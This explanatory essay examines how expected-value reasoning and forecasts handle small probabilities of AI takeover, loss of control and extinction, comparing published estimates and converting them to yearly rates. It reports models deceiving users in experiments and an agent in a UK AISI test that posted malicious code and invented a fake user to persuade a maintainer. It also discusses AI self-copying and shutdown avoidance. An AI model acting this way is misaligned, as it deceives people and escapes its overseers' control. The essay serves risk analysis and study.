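# Expected-value reasoning about small probabilities of AI catastrophe in the near term

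## What does it mean to weigh a small chance of losing control of AI?

Expected-value reasoning is a method for choosing between actions whose outcomes are uncertain. Someone who reasons this way lists the possible outcomes of each action, multiplies how good or bad each outcome would be by its probability, adds up the products and prefers the action with the highest total. Insurers use this method routinely, and in recent years people have begun to apply it to the possibility that humans will lose control of artificial intelligence (AI), perhaps within a few years. Many of the probabilities people state for this are well under one half, the possible harm is enormous, and there are no past cases from which to estimate the probability.

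The subject reached a mass audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), replied that Coxon was right. "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade," he wrote, in a post quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. According to the radio station Gaydio, Hubinger also said that the risk from present models is low and that his worry was AI that builds smarter versions of itself.

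Readers disagreed about the post. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that many saw it as a communications blunder or as fear marketing shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, treated it as a confession by a company building a weapon. Darren Jones, a British politician, cited it in a letter calling for a treaty. Axios suggested that "10%" can be shorthand inside an AI lab for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, whereas a passenger who heard the same figure from Boeing's head of safety would get off the plane.

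### Four different events

Part of the confusion is over which event the 10% refers to. Hubinger's figure is for the death of every human. Samuel Marks, a colleague who posted the same night, wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", which is a broader category. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board the same week, described a "meaningful risk" of a different event, "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", as quoted in Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). Christiano added that most people could die if that happened, so he treats the deaths as a possible result of losing control rather than part of its definition.

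Loss of control happens when AI systems act against human wishes in ways people can no longer correct or stop. Official definitions differ on how severe the loss must be. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the science, reserves the term for cases where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes it as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A model that its developers could not reliably shut down for a week would seem to meet the European definition but not the report's.

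An AI takeover is a loss of control in which AI systems gain decisive power over humanity, whether or not anyone dies. But enough disruption can also make humans lose control without any AI gaining it, as *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues at length. For example, if AI systems wrecked the networks that run power and payments, people would have lost control of their affairs even though no AI was governing them.

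The other two events, global catastrophe and extinction, are defined by how many people die. A global catastrophe kills at least 10% of the world's population, roughly 820 million people today, and extinction leaves nobody alive. Forecasters often use a threshold of about 10%. For instance, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked its panel about deaths on that scale from any cause, and separately about deaths on that scale that AI directly causes.

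These definitions constrain the probabilities a person can consistently assign. Every takeover is a loss of control, so takeover can't be more probable than loss of control. Every AI-caused extinction is also an AI-caused global catastrophe, so Hubinger must put the chance of such a catastrophe above 10% as well, presumably by some margin. Takeover could be more or less probable than catastrophe, because AI systems might take power and leave people alive, and a terrorist might use an obedient AI to design a pathogen that kills a billion people.

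Extinction also needs more of an argument than the other outcomes. As Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, people live all over the planet in very different circumstances, so a case for extinction has to explain why rescue, adaptation and survival would fail everywhere. Evidence that AI could do terrible damage is not enough to show this.

Estimates of the chance of an AI disaster depend heavily on which event is counted, as one person's numbers show. In 2023 Christiano published a set of guesses, which *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* lays out. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. He put the chance that most humans die within ten years of the building of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete at 20%, with 11 points coming from takeover and 9 from other causes, such as more destructive wars during a period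 of rapid change. With a further 15% for humanity ruining its prospects in some other way, he put the chance of an irreversibly bad future at 46%. His "p(doom)", shorthand for the probability of an AI disaster, could therefore accurately be given as 11, 20, 22 or 46%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the 46% alongside other people's figures, with a warning that the entries are hard to compare because some mean extinction, some mean permanent disempowerment and many give no date.

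Estimates from historical analogies show the same kind of gap. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas-Groff (2023) examined the odds suggested by classes of past events that a transition to human-level AI might resemble. The average odds of AI-caused extinction by 2070 ranged from about 0.03% to 4%, depending on how the classes were combined. The average odds of AI coming to control the resources that humans now control ranged from 16% to 26%.

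Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* predicts that a takeover would kill a large fraction of people but probably not everyone. It says that on typical worldviews, whether the expected share of deaths is 25% or 90% should make little difference to anyone's plans. That seems right for someone who already regards takeover as a disaster worth great effort to prevent, but less so for someone comparing deaths from AI with deaths from other causes, since the higher figure means more than three times as many deaths.

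### What kind of thing a 10% is

In 1662 a London merchant, John Graunt, worked out from parish death records that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. Anyone could repeat the calculation from the same records. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* uses Graunt's figure as its model of a measured frequency, a probability that is a ratio of counted cases.

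Hubinger's 10% is a credence rather than a ratio of that sort, since AI has never killed everyone and could do so only once. A credence is a probability that expresses how strongly a person believes something. Someone with a 10% credence in an event is about as confident that it will happen as that they would draw a red ball, blindfolded, from an urn where 10 of the 100 balls are red. A person's credences must be consistent, so those for an event and its absence must add up to 100%, and an event can't get a lower credence than one of its own special cases. These rules allow two well-informed people to hold credences of 1% and 50% in the same event without either making a mistake in logic.

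Cosmos Institute objects to that freedom. A 30% estimate of catastrophe allows for either outcome, so neither can show it to be wrong. The institute argues that a claim that cannot be wrong about the world gives no information about it. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network pioneer, partly agrees. He has given a figure of 10–20%, but told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess" (Scribner, 2026, *Here's how AI could kill us all*).

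A decent reply, made on the blog worldspiritsockpuppet, is that investors do not dismiss a possible bankruptcy as speculation, even though a given company rarely goes bankrupt more than once. They informally estimate the probability, and their estimates affect the share price. So people do act on credences about one-off events, with large sums at stake, and would be foolish not to. But the example does not establish that credences about AI are any good. Investors who misjudge bankruptcies lose money on many companies and learn from it, and nobody can practice predicting extinction in that way.

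### Multiplying

Expected value combines a credence with a judgement of how much is at stake. For an action with *n* possible outcomes the formula is

EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

where each p is the probability of an outcome if one takes the action, each v is the value of that outcome, and the p's add up to 1.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, gives a one-line application. Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal, was giving up mathematical research to work on AI safety and was founding an institute to bring in other mathematicians. If they could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, Gowers writes, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. The sum takes a world population of about 8.2 billion:

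0.001 × 8,200,000,000 = 8,200,000

This calculation is correct only if "0.1%" means 0.1 percentage points, for example a fall from 10% to 9.9%. Cutting a 10% risk by a thousandth of its value would lower it only to 9.99% and save an expected 820,000 lives.

Eight million is an average over two possible outcomes. On these numbers, there is one chance in 1,000 that the institute's work saves everybody and 999 chances in 1,000 that it makes no difference to whether humanity survives. The calculation does not require an estimate of the total risk, provided the total is at least 0.1%, because going from 10% to 9.9% is worth exactly as much as going from 0.3% to 0.2%. It does depend on whether a group of mathematicians can lower the probability by that much, and Gowers says only what follows if they can. By Gowers's account, even Tsimerman thinks a treaty to slow AI down would do far more. Gowers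 joined the institute's advisory panel out of uncertainty about how worried to be, and does not claim to have settled the question since.

### Why an unlikely outcome can decide a choice

A 10% risk of disaster can be worth guarding against, though a common reaction is that the disaster probably won't happen. The philosopher John Broome (2013) explains why in *A Small Chance of Disaster*. A house is unlikely to catch fire, but a sensible owner may still buy a fire extinguisher, because a fire would be so bad that even a small chance of one can outweigh the price.

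Suppose a house has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious fire each year, the fire would cost $300,000, and a $40 extinguisher would stop half of such fires. The expected loss is $300 a year, and the extinguisher reduces that by $150. Buying it is the right decision even though the owner won't need it in 999 years out of 1,000.

An insurer has to cover its costs, so it might charge $400 a year for fire insurance against that expected loss of $300, and the customer loses money on average. People buy the policy anyway because losing a home is far more than a thousand times as bad as losing $300. The v's in the formula therefore have to measure how much outcomes matter, which need not be proportional to dollars. Broome notes that the modern form of the theory, which Frank Ramsey developed, replaces goodness with "utility", a quantity that leaves room for extra caution about risky prospects, though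 Broome prefers the older rule of maximizing expected goodness.

Broome, writing about climate change, complains that scientists report the most likely warming when the unlikely extremes may matter more. In more than half of the published estimates that Broome cites, doubling carbon dioxide has a greater than 5% chance of eventually causing more than 6.7°C of warming. Warming that large could reduce the human population and might cause extinction.

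Broome then qualifies this argument, saying that a small chance of disaster can dominate a decision but that whether it does depends on arithmetic and ethics. The likely course of climate change will kill tens of millions of people. A catastrophe that would kill billions and has a one in a hundred chance of happening also has an expected toll of tens of millions, so it does not far outweigh the ordinary harm. It does so only if we count the people who would never be born. Broome conservatively estimates that extinction at some point in the next few thousand years would prevent tens of trillions of people from existing. But many people feel that failing to add people to the world is no loss.

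With AI, the result of the same arithmetic depends on the starting probability. At Hubinger's 10%, the expected toll of extinction is about 820 million people now alive, which is alarming even without counting future generations. At one in 10,000, it is 820,000, fewer than die worldwide in an ordinary week, and the case for treating AI as an overriding concern depends much more on counting people not yet born. Even smaller probabilities raise the puzzle philosophers call Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny chance seems to justify anything if the stakes are large enough.

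### Known odds and deep uncertainty

So the probability matters a good deal, but the house fire example makes probabilities look easier to estimate than they are, because insurers have long records of fires. In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where one can calculate the odds, as in roulette, from uncertainty, where the situation is too poorly understood to calculate them. Analysts now use the term "deep uncertainty" for cases where people do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities or the model that would produce them.

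*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) uses a six-sided die to show how randomness and ignorance combine. Suppose you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. Judging by those sides, the chance of rolling a star is one third. But the other three sides could all be blank or all have stars, so the true chance could be anywhere from one sixth to four sixths. Looking at the unseen sides would settle which it is. The result of the roll would still be random, and no amount of study will change that.

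Lohn thinks the odds of AI catastrophe are mostly unknown, and the evidence favours that view. There is no series of earlier cases from which to estimate them. The outcome depends on systems that do not exist yet and on how companies, governments and the public respond to them. In one study that Lohn cites, estimates from a sceptical group and a worried group differ by a factor of 250. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the likelihood, nature and timing of loss of control "unusually ambiguous".

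Still, some parts of the AI question can be measured. Researchers can run a model thousands of times and count how often it deceives its users, and Lohn mentions an experiment in which models kept up deceptive behaviour 85% of the time. That frequency is as solid as Graunt's, but it covers only one of many steps, and there are no comparable data for those that involve strategy, politics and future capabilities. Some theorists deny that Knight's distinction matters, because a person can always state a credence, however little they know. Any such credence can be used in Gowers's formula, but the formula does not distinguish a 10% based on a century of fire records from a 10% based on a hunch.

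A figure like Hubinger's raises three questions. Is the number sound, given who produced it and how? Is one number enough, when it doesn't show which event it refers to or how little is known about that event's probability? And even if the number is sound, is multiplying it by the stakes the right way to decide what to do?

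## What probabilities are given for the next few years?

Published probabilities of an AI disaster in the next few years run from one in 10,000 to about one in two. The low figure is the median forecast of four AI models that AI will kill a tenth of humanity within twelve months. The high figure is Paul Christiano's estimate for an AI takeover within three years if development continues at full speed. Part of the gap arises because the estimates cover different events, periods and conditions, but a large disagreement remains.

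### Forecasts of a global catastrophe

Two of the most systematic sources come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people and machines predict events. In September 2026 it launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard of forecasts by AI models. According to its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), the institute uses the four models that score highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of performance on many tests, with only one allowed from each model family. At launch these were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. The institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) describes the weekly procedure, in which each model searches the web, reads sources and submits probabilities with a short rationale. The headline figure is the median, which is the midpoint between the middle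 two of the four forecasts.

On 10 September 2026, the median probability of a global catastrophe with AI as its proximate cause was 0.01% within 12 months, 0.47% by the end of 2030, 6% by the end of 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. For a global catastrophe from any cause, the medians over the same periods were 0.04%, 1.1%, 8.5% and 19%. On these numbers, AI accounts for about a quarter of the risk in the coming year and about 70% of the risk by 2050. The models' forecasts of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra).

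The institute also surveys people, through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel includes AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are generalists who forecast accurately in past tournaments. Wave 9 of the survey ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The median expert gave an AI-caused global catastrophe a probability of 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. The AI models gave somewhat higher probabilities for every date.

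In the same survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how likely an AI-caused global catastrophe would be under different scenarios for AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is no more than a capable assistant to human workers, and the median expert put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08%. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks, and the median forecast was 1%. The institute summarizes the increase from slow to rapid as roughly fivefold. That matches the forecasts for 2050, which rise from 1% to 5%, and for 2100, which rise from 2% to 10%, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold.

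A conditional forecast feeds into an unconditional one through the probability of its condition. Suppose the world had to be either slow or rapid, and one person held all three of the panel's figures for 2030. That person would have to think rapid progress about 24% likely, because

0.24 × 1% + 0.76 × 0.08% ≈ 0.3%

The panel's forecasts are more complicated than this calculation, because progress can fall between the two scenarios and the medians for different questions can come from different people. But the calculation shows why two experts who agree about what rapid progress would bring can still give quite different overall figures.

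The AI models also gave higher probabilities when they assumed faster progress, although their assumption was much milder. The institute had each model forecast the top score on the capabilities index six months ahead, then assume the score would be at the 75th percentile of that forecast. Under this assumption, the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 was 1.42 times as high, which would raise 0.47% to about 0.67%.

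### What a looser definition does to the numbers

A survey of 272 experts from 37 countries produced far higher figures for almost the same period. Researchers at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland ran it in late 2025, according to MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (June 2026). They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer, see how the rest of the group answered and why, and then answer again. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that the experts judged that 18 of 24 types of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if governments and organizations took no additional measures against them.

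The MIT study's 10% is not directly comparable with LEAP's 0.3%, because the MIT study sets a much lower threshold for catastrophe. In that study, "catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or harm to society on a similar scale that is hard to count, such as the collapse of democratic norms or of privacy. A million deaths is less than one eight-hundredth of the toll that defines a global catastrophe. Ordinary crime may soon cause losses not far below $100 billion. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, and LEAP's median expert expected $70 billion in 2031 if AI progress is rapid, with a one in four chance of $93 billion or more.

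The MIT researchers also reported means, while LEAP's figures are medians. If nine experts say 1% and one says 91%, the mean is 10% and the median is 1%. The 24 percentages can't be added to get a total risk, because one event, such as a criminal using AI to launch a cyberattack on a power grid, could count under several headings.

LEAP is a cleaner test of how much the definition matters, because the institute asked the same panel about a strict and a loose version. The loose event was an AI-driven incident that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave it a 62% chance by the end of 2050, about 30 times the 2% given to an AI-caused global catastrophe by the same date. Experts gave even odds that the loose event, if it happens, will happen by 2035, which implies a chance of roughly 31% by then.

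The MIT experts also considered a scenario in which governments and organizations make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. In that scenario, all 24 risks stayed above 5%, but only five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralization of power. Most of those five have little to do with losing control of AI, so the study is more informative about AI's harms in general than about takeover.

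### What individual researchers say

The highest near-term figures come from people who work on AI safety. Paul Christiano said in an interview published on 16 November 2026 that the chance of AI taking over or disempowering humanity over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Headlines that give this as "10%" make a rough estimate sound more exact than it was. He thought the risk would be significantly more than 10% if developers went ahead at full speed, without precautions that slowed them down much. He was speaking as a private citizen, not for OpenAI's board (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

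Some of the reasoning behind the number is visible. Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development does not slow, and thought it quite likely that humans would at some point become unable to control the systems that a very fast transition produced. If, for illustration, half of such transitions ended in takeover, the risk at full speed would be

1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, or about 17%

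This fits "significantly more than 10%", and the lower overall figure allows for the possibility that developers slow down. Someone who puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at 3% would get 1.5% from the same calculation.

News reports have also attributed to Christiano a figure near 50% over three years. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) makes this conditional on AI labs failing to take proactive steps. The one-year estimate comes from the podcast, but the three-year figure comes from a lecture he gave in Toronto a week earlier, on 9 November. In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) quotes the lecture at length and reports Christiano as saying that takeover within three years is "something like a coin flip" if AI development continues as rapidly as possible.

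The two versions of the condition aren't equivalent. A slowdown forced by governments, with no voluntary action by the labs, would meet the condition in EconoTimes but not the one in Wells. Wells's version is probably closer to what Christiano meant, since it matches how he talked about full-speed development in the podcast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, words the forecast similarly, as a 50% chance of a disastrous end if we press ahead as fast as we can, but gives no time frame.

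Christiano hopes the true risk is lower than the coin flip, because he hopes governments will intervene, but according to Wells he added that even then it "remains exceptionally high". The coin flip therefore shouldn't be quoted as his overall estimate.

At a summit held by the Indian broadcaster NDTV on 23 October 2026, Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance that AI kills humanity within ten years at one in three, according to EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI's 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026). He said this was an intuitive judgement based on his experience in AI safety, and that the outcome depends on what people do next. A month earlier, in the *Guardian*, he had put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly one in three, but gave no date in that passage. For both figures to be exact, nearly every takeover would have to come within ten years and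 kill everyone. It seems more likely that Turner uses "one in three" to express how alarmed he is about a group of related outcomes.

The table sets these estimates side by side, along with Evan Hubinger's.

| Who | Date (2026 unless stated) | Event | Window | Condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, AIRO: median of four AI models | 10 September | Global catastrophe, AI the proximate cause | 12 months | None | 0.01% |
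| AIRO | 10 September | Same | By end of 2030 | None | 0.47% |
| AIRO | 10 September | Same | By end of 2050 | None | 6% |
| AIRO | 10 September | Same | By 2100 | None | 12.3% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP: median expert | 19 May to 10 June | Global catastrophe directly caused by AI | By 2030 | None | 0.3% |
| LEAP | 19 May to 10 June | Same | By 2030 | Slow AI progress | 0.08% |
| LEAP | 19 May to 10 June | Same | By 2030 | Rapid AI progress | 1% |
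| MIT: mean of 272 experts | Late 2025 | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in damage, or comparable social harm | 2025 to 2030 | No additional measures | At least 10% for each of 18 risks |
| Christiano, in Patel | 16 November | AI takeover | One year | None | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| Christiano, in Patel | 16 November | AI takeover | One year | Full speed, few precautions | Significantly above 10% |
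| Christiano, in Wells | 9 November | AI takeover | Three years | Development as fast as possible | About 50% |
| Hubinger | September | Death of every human | Ten years | None stated | Above 10% |
| Turner, in EconoTimes | 23 October | AI kills humanity | Ten years | None stated | One in three |

### Why the figures are so far apart

The estimates differ partly because some measure takeover and others measure mass death. Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals "call the shots", and that anyone who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. AIRO's catastrophe figures would exclude a takeover that left most people alive.

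But this can't account for most of the gap. Christiano's three years end in November 2029, inside the window of AIRO's forecast for 2030, so one can compare the two directly. If takeover has a 50% chance by then and an AI-caused global catastrophe has a 0.47% chance by the end of 2030, fewer than one takeover in 100 could kill a tenth of the world's population within AIRO's window. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during or shortly after a takeover, and Redwood Research predicts that a large fraction would. If half of takeovers were deadly enough to kill a tenth of the population, a 50% chance of takeover would imply a 25% chance of a global catastrophe, about fifty times AIRO's figure.

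The full-speed condition also doesn't explain the difference. To get from a 50% risk at full speed to an overall risk of about 1%, someone would have to be nearly certain both that development will slow and that slowing will remove nearly all the danger, and Christiano believes neither.

The estimates also depend on who gives them. Hubinger, Turner and Christiano have all worked on making AI safe, and people tend to enter that field because they already think the danger is serious. But they have studied the problem for longer than most survey respondents, so their concern could come from either that earlier belief or greater knowledge. News coverage also favors high estimates, because a researcher who puts the risk at 0.2% rarely makes headlines. The low figures have a weakness too, because AIRO's models search the web before they answer and can find earlier panels' forecasts. This may partly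 explain their rough agreement with LEAP.

Some of LEAP's experts might give higher figures today, because the survey closed on 10 June. In November, Christiano said that the trend of the previous three to six months had been extremely alarming to people who follow the field closely. Constantin reports that Christiano pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had produced in about a month. LEAP's experts hadn't seen those results when they answered.

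Some of the remaining disagreement is about how soon very capable AI will arrive. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) summarizes a late November conversation between Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo about an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves itself. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that one will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50% and expected superintelligence in 2027. They agreed that this was not a huge difference in probability and that either figure calls for a serious plan. They also disagreed about how well AI systems would treat people if they far outnumbered and outthought them, and about how reassuring it is that current systems mostly behave nicely.

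A gap between 20% and 50% is a factor of two and a half, which is nowhere near enough to explain a factor of fifty. The rest has to come from different views about what happens once such AI exists. LEAP's rapid scenario grants that AI will match or surpass the best humans by 2030, and the median expert still gave an AI-caused global catastrophe only a 1% chance by 2030 and a 10% chance by 2100. (The 2030 figure is low partly because AI that reached this level late in the decade would have little time left in the window to do harm.)

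The panel's written explanations give some idea why. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would kill as much as a tenth of humanity, and some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first. Many evidently think governments will act, since the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Christiano is less confident that anyone will respond in time. He told Patel that risk assessment and governance are probably not mature enough for people to notice when things start to go wrong.

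### Sceptics and worried experts in one project

Forecasters already disagreed this much before the current generation of AI. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and subject experts forecast threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another. Ezra Karger explains in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that the organizers asked separately about human extinction and catastrophe by several dates, and defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years. The superforecasters' median probability of a catastrophe caused by AI was 0.01% by 2030, 0.73% by 2050 and 2.13% by 2100. The AI experts' medians were 0.35%, 5% and 12%.

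Those numbers are now mainly of historical interest. The experts' figure for 2030 is strikingly close to LEAP's 0.3% from four years later, but the two panels had different members, so the match doesn't show that expert opinion hasn't changed.

The tournament left open why thoughtful people disagreed so much, and the Forecasting Research Institute followed it in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find the source of their disagreement. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports the results. The 22 participants were 11 sceptics (nine superforecasters and two subject experts) and 11 experts concerned about AI, whom the team found through the effective altruism movement and staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. The organizers chose people because they disagreed strongly, so the gap between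 the groups doesn't measure how divided experts are in general.

Over eight weeks the participants read background material, wrote forecasts, and argued online and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant spent 31. The main question was the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe, roughly meaning extinction or the collapse of civilization, by 2100. During the project, the median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among sceptics and fell from 25% to 20% among concerned participants. Many participants said that the project's arguments were not what had changed their minds.

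Misunderstanding does not seem to be the cause of the disagreement, since Rosenberg and colleagues found that each group could summarize the other's arguments well. However, a reader who commented on the published summary noticed that the sceptics' account of the concerned position left out the first reason on the concerned group's own list. This was the claim that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right, some of them unlikely.

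The team then looked for short-term questions that might bring the groups together. It asked participants to propose "cruxes", events that would mostly be settled by 2030 and whose outcome would change their forecasts for 2100 as much as possible. For the median pair of opponents, who stood 22.7 percentage points apart, the team expected one of the best questions to close about 1.2 points of the gap, or 5% of it. Rosenberg and colleagues note that this is to be expected when people disagree a lot, since they would probably disagree less already if one question could resolve much of the dispute.

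One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could do things like copy itself autonomously and avoid shutdown. The sceptics generally did not find theoretical arguments persuasive but said that real demonstrations would shift their views. The concerned participants would worry less if years of progress went by without these abilities appearing. Neither group would have changed its views much because of AI's near-term economic effects or progress in many of its ordinary abilities, though these are common topics in public debate about AI.

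Some evidence of the kind the sceptics asked for has since appeared. In *'Sock puppets'*, Field (2026) recounts an example from Christiano's Toronto lectures, in which the UK AI Security Institute tested an agent running on Anthropic's Claude. The agent posted malicious code on a public software site and, when the project's human maintainer stood in its way, invented a user to help persuade the maintainer that the code was acceptable. The test demonstrated deception, but it fell well short of demonstrating an AI that can copy itself and resist shutdown.

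The two groups also had different instincts about how to forecast. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, which makes rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned participants started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived, and gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. Another commenter suggested that this greater reliance on theory may have little to do with the people involved, because anyone who predicts a break with all of history has to explain why it will happen, whereas a sceptic can point to the record. This seems right, but it doesn't make a long argument any more reliable.

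The groups' long-run forecasts were much closer. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI will outperform humans in more than 95% of economically important kinds of thinking by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. For severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, meaning extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being, the median probability was 30% among the sceptics and 40% among the concerned. The concerned participants placed most of that risk before 2100, while the sceptics spread it more evenly over the period. The median forecast for when AI will replace humans as the main force determining the future was 2045 among the concerned and 2450 among the sceptics.

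Much of the dispute is therefore about timing. However, the thousand-year question also covered milder outcomes than the question about 2100, so some of the agreement must come from that. The participants still disagreed about how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society will respond to the danger. Agreement on the thousand-year risk is of little help in making a decision about the next few years, because the sceptics' 30% is compatible with almost no danger this decade. The sceptics considered even their own forecasts for this century worryingly high.

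## How does the length of the window change the answer?

In autumn 2026, two news stories reported estimates that put the risk from AI at about 10%. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reported Evan Hubinger's estimate for the next ten years, and Constantin reported Paul Christiano's for the next year. If the risk were the same every year, Christiano's estimate would imply roughly ten times the annual risk that Hubinger's does.

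### From a window to a yearly rate

One way to compare figures for different windows is to convert each into a hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that the event happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard rate has a constant value λ (the Greek letter lambda) per year, the probability that the event happens within T years is

P = 1 − exp(−λT)

where exp(−λT) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power −λT. To see where this comes from, cut the window into n short intervals. The chance of getting through one interval is about 1 − λT/n, so the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − λT/n)ⁿ. As n grows, that approaches exp(−λT), and P is whatever remains.

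A 10% risk each year leaves a 90% chance of getting through the year. The chance of getting through three such years is 0.9³, or about 73%, so the three-year risk is about 27%. Over ten years, the risk is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Adding the ten yearly risks would give 100%, which is too high because if humanity loses control of AI for good in year two, it can't lose it again in year five.

The same steps can be reversed to turn a ten-year estimate into a yearly one. Alex Turner's estimate of one in three over ten years leaves a two-thirds chance of getting through the decade. The tenth root of two thirds is about 0.96, so the risk is about 4% a year. The table converts five estimates this way, assuming a constant yearly risk for each.

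| Estimate | Event | As stated | One year | Three years | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, in Wells | AI takeover, at full speed | About 50% in three years | 21% | 50% | 90% |
| Christiano, in Patel | AI takeover | Nearer 10% than 1% in one year (taken as 10%) | 10% | 27% | 65% |
| Turner, in EconoTimes | AI kills humanity | One in three in ten years | 4% | 11% | 33% |
| Hubinger, in Tom's Hardware | Death of every human | Above 10% in ten years (taken as 10%) | 1% | 3% | 10% |
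| AIRO, from the Forecasting Research Institute | AI-caused global catastrophe | 0.47% by end of 2030 | 0.11% | 0.33% | 1.1% |

The estimates are for different events, so the table compares only the arithmetic. Christiano's 10% a year for takeover and Hubinger's 1% for extinction would be compatible if one takeover in ten killed everyone.

An estimate without a date can't be converted to an annual risk. Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)* converts two forecasts of AI-caused extinction by 2100 from the 2022 forecasting tournament to annual risks. The superforecasters' 0.38% becomes about 1 in 20,000 a year, and the AI experts' 3% becomes about 1 in 2,500. Globaia compares these with the 1 in 10,000 a year that we tolerate for a single dam. It leaves out a well-known 10% estimate from a survey of AI researchers because the survey set no date.

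An average over most of a century can also hide a decade of much higher risk. If the experts' entire 3% fell within ten years, the annual risk in that decade would be about 1 in 330.

### Rates that rise and fall

Forecasts for several dates show whether the forecaster expects a constant annual risk. AIRO, the dashboard of forecasts by AI models, gave an AI-caused global catastrophe a 0.01% chance in the twelve months from 10 September 2026 and a 0.47% chance by the end of 2030. That leaves 0.46 percentage points for the remaining 3.3 years, or about 0.14% a year. AIRO's figures also imply a 99.53% chance of avoiding a catastrophe through 2030 and a 94% chance of avoiding one through 2050. Dividing the second figure by the first gives a 94.4% chance of avoiding a catastrophe from 2031 through 2050 if none has happened before then, which is equivalent to a risk of 0.29% a year.

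If "by 2030" means by the end of that year, the expert panel's medians of 0.3%, 2% and 5% give a second set of rates.

| Period | AIRO, rate per year | Expert panel, rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| First 12 months | 0.01% | No forecast |
| From then to end of 2030 (panel: from June 2026) | 0.14% | 0.07% |
| 2031 to 2050 | 0.29% | 0.09% |
| 2051 to 2100 | 0.14% | 0.06% |

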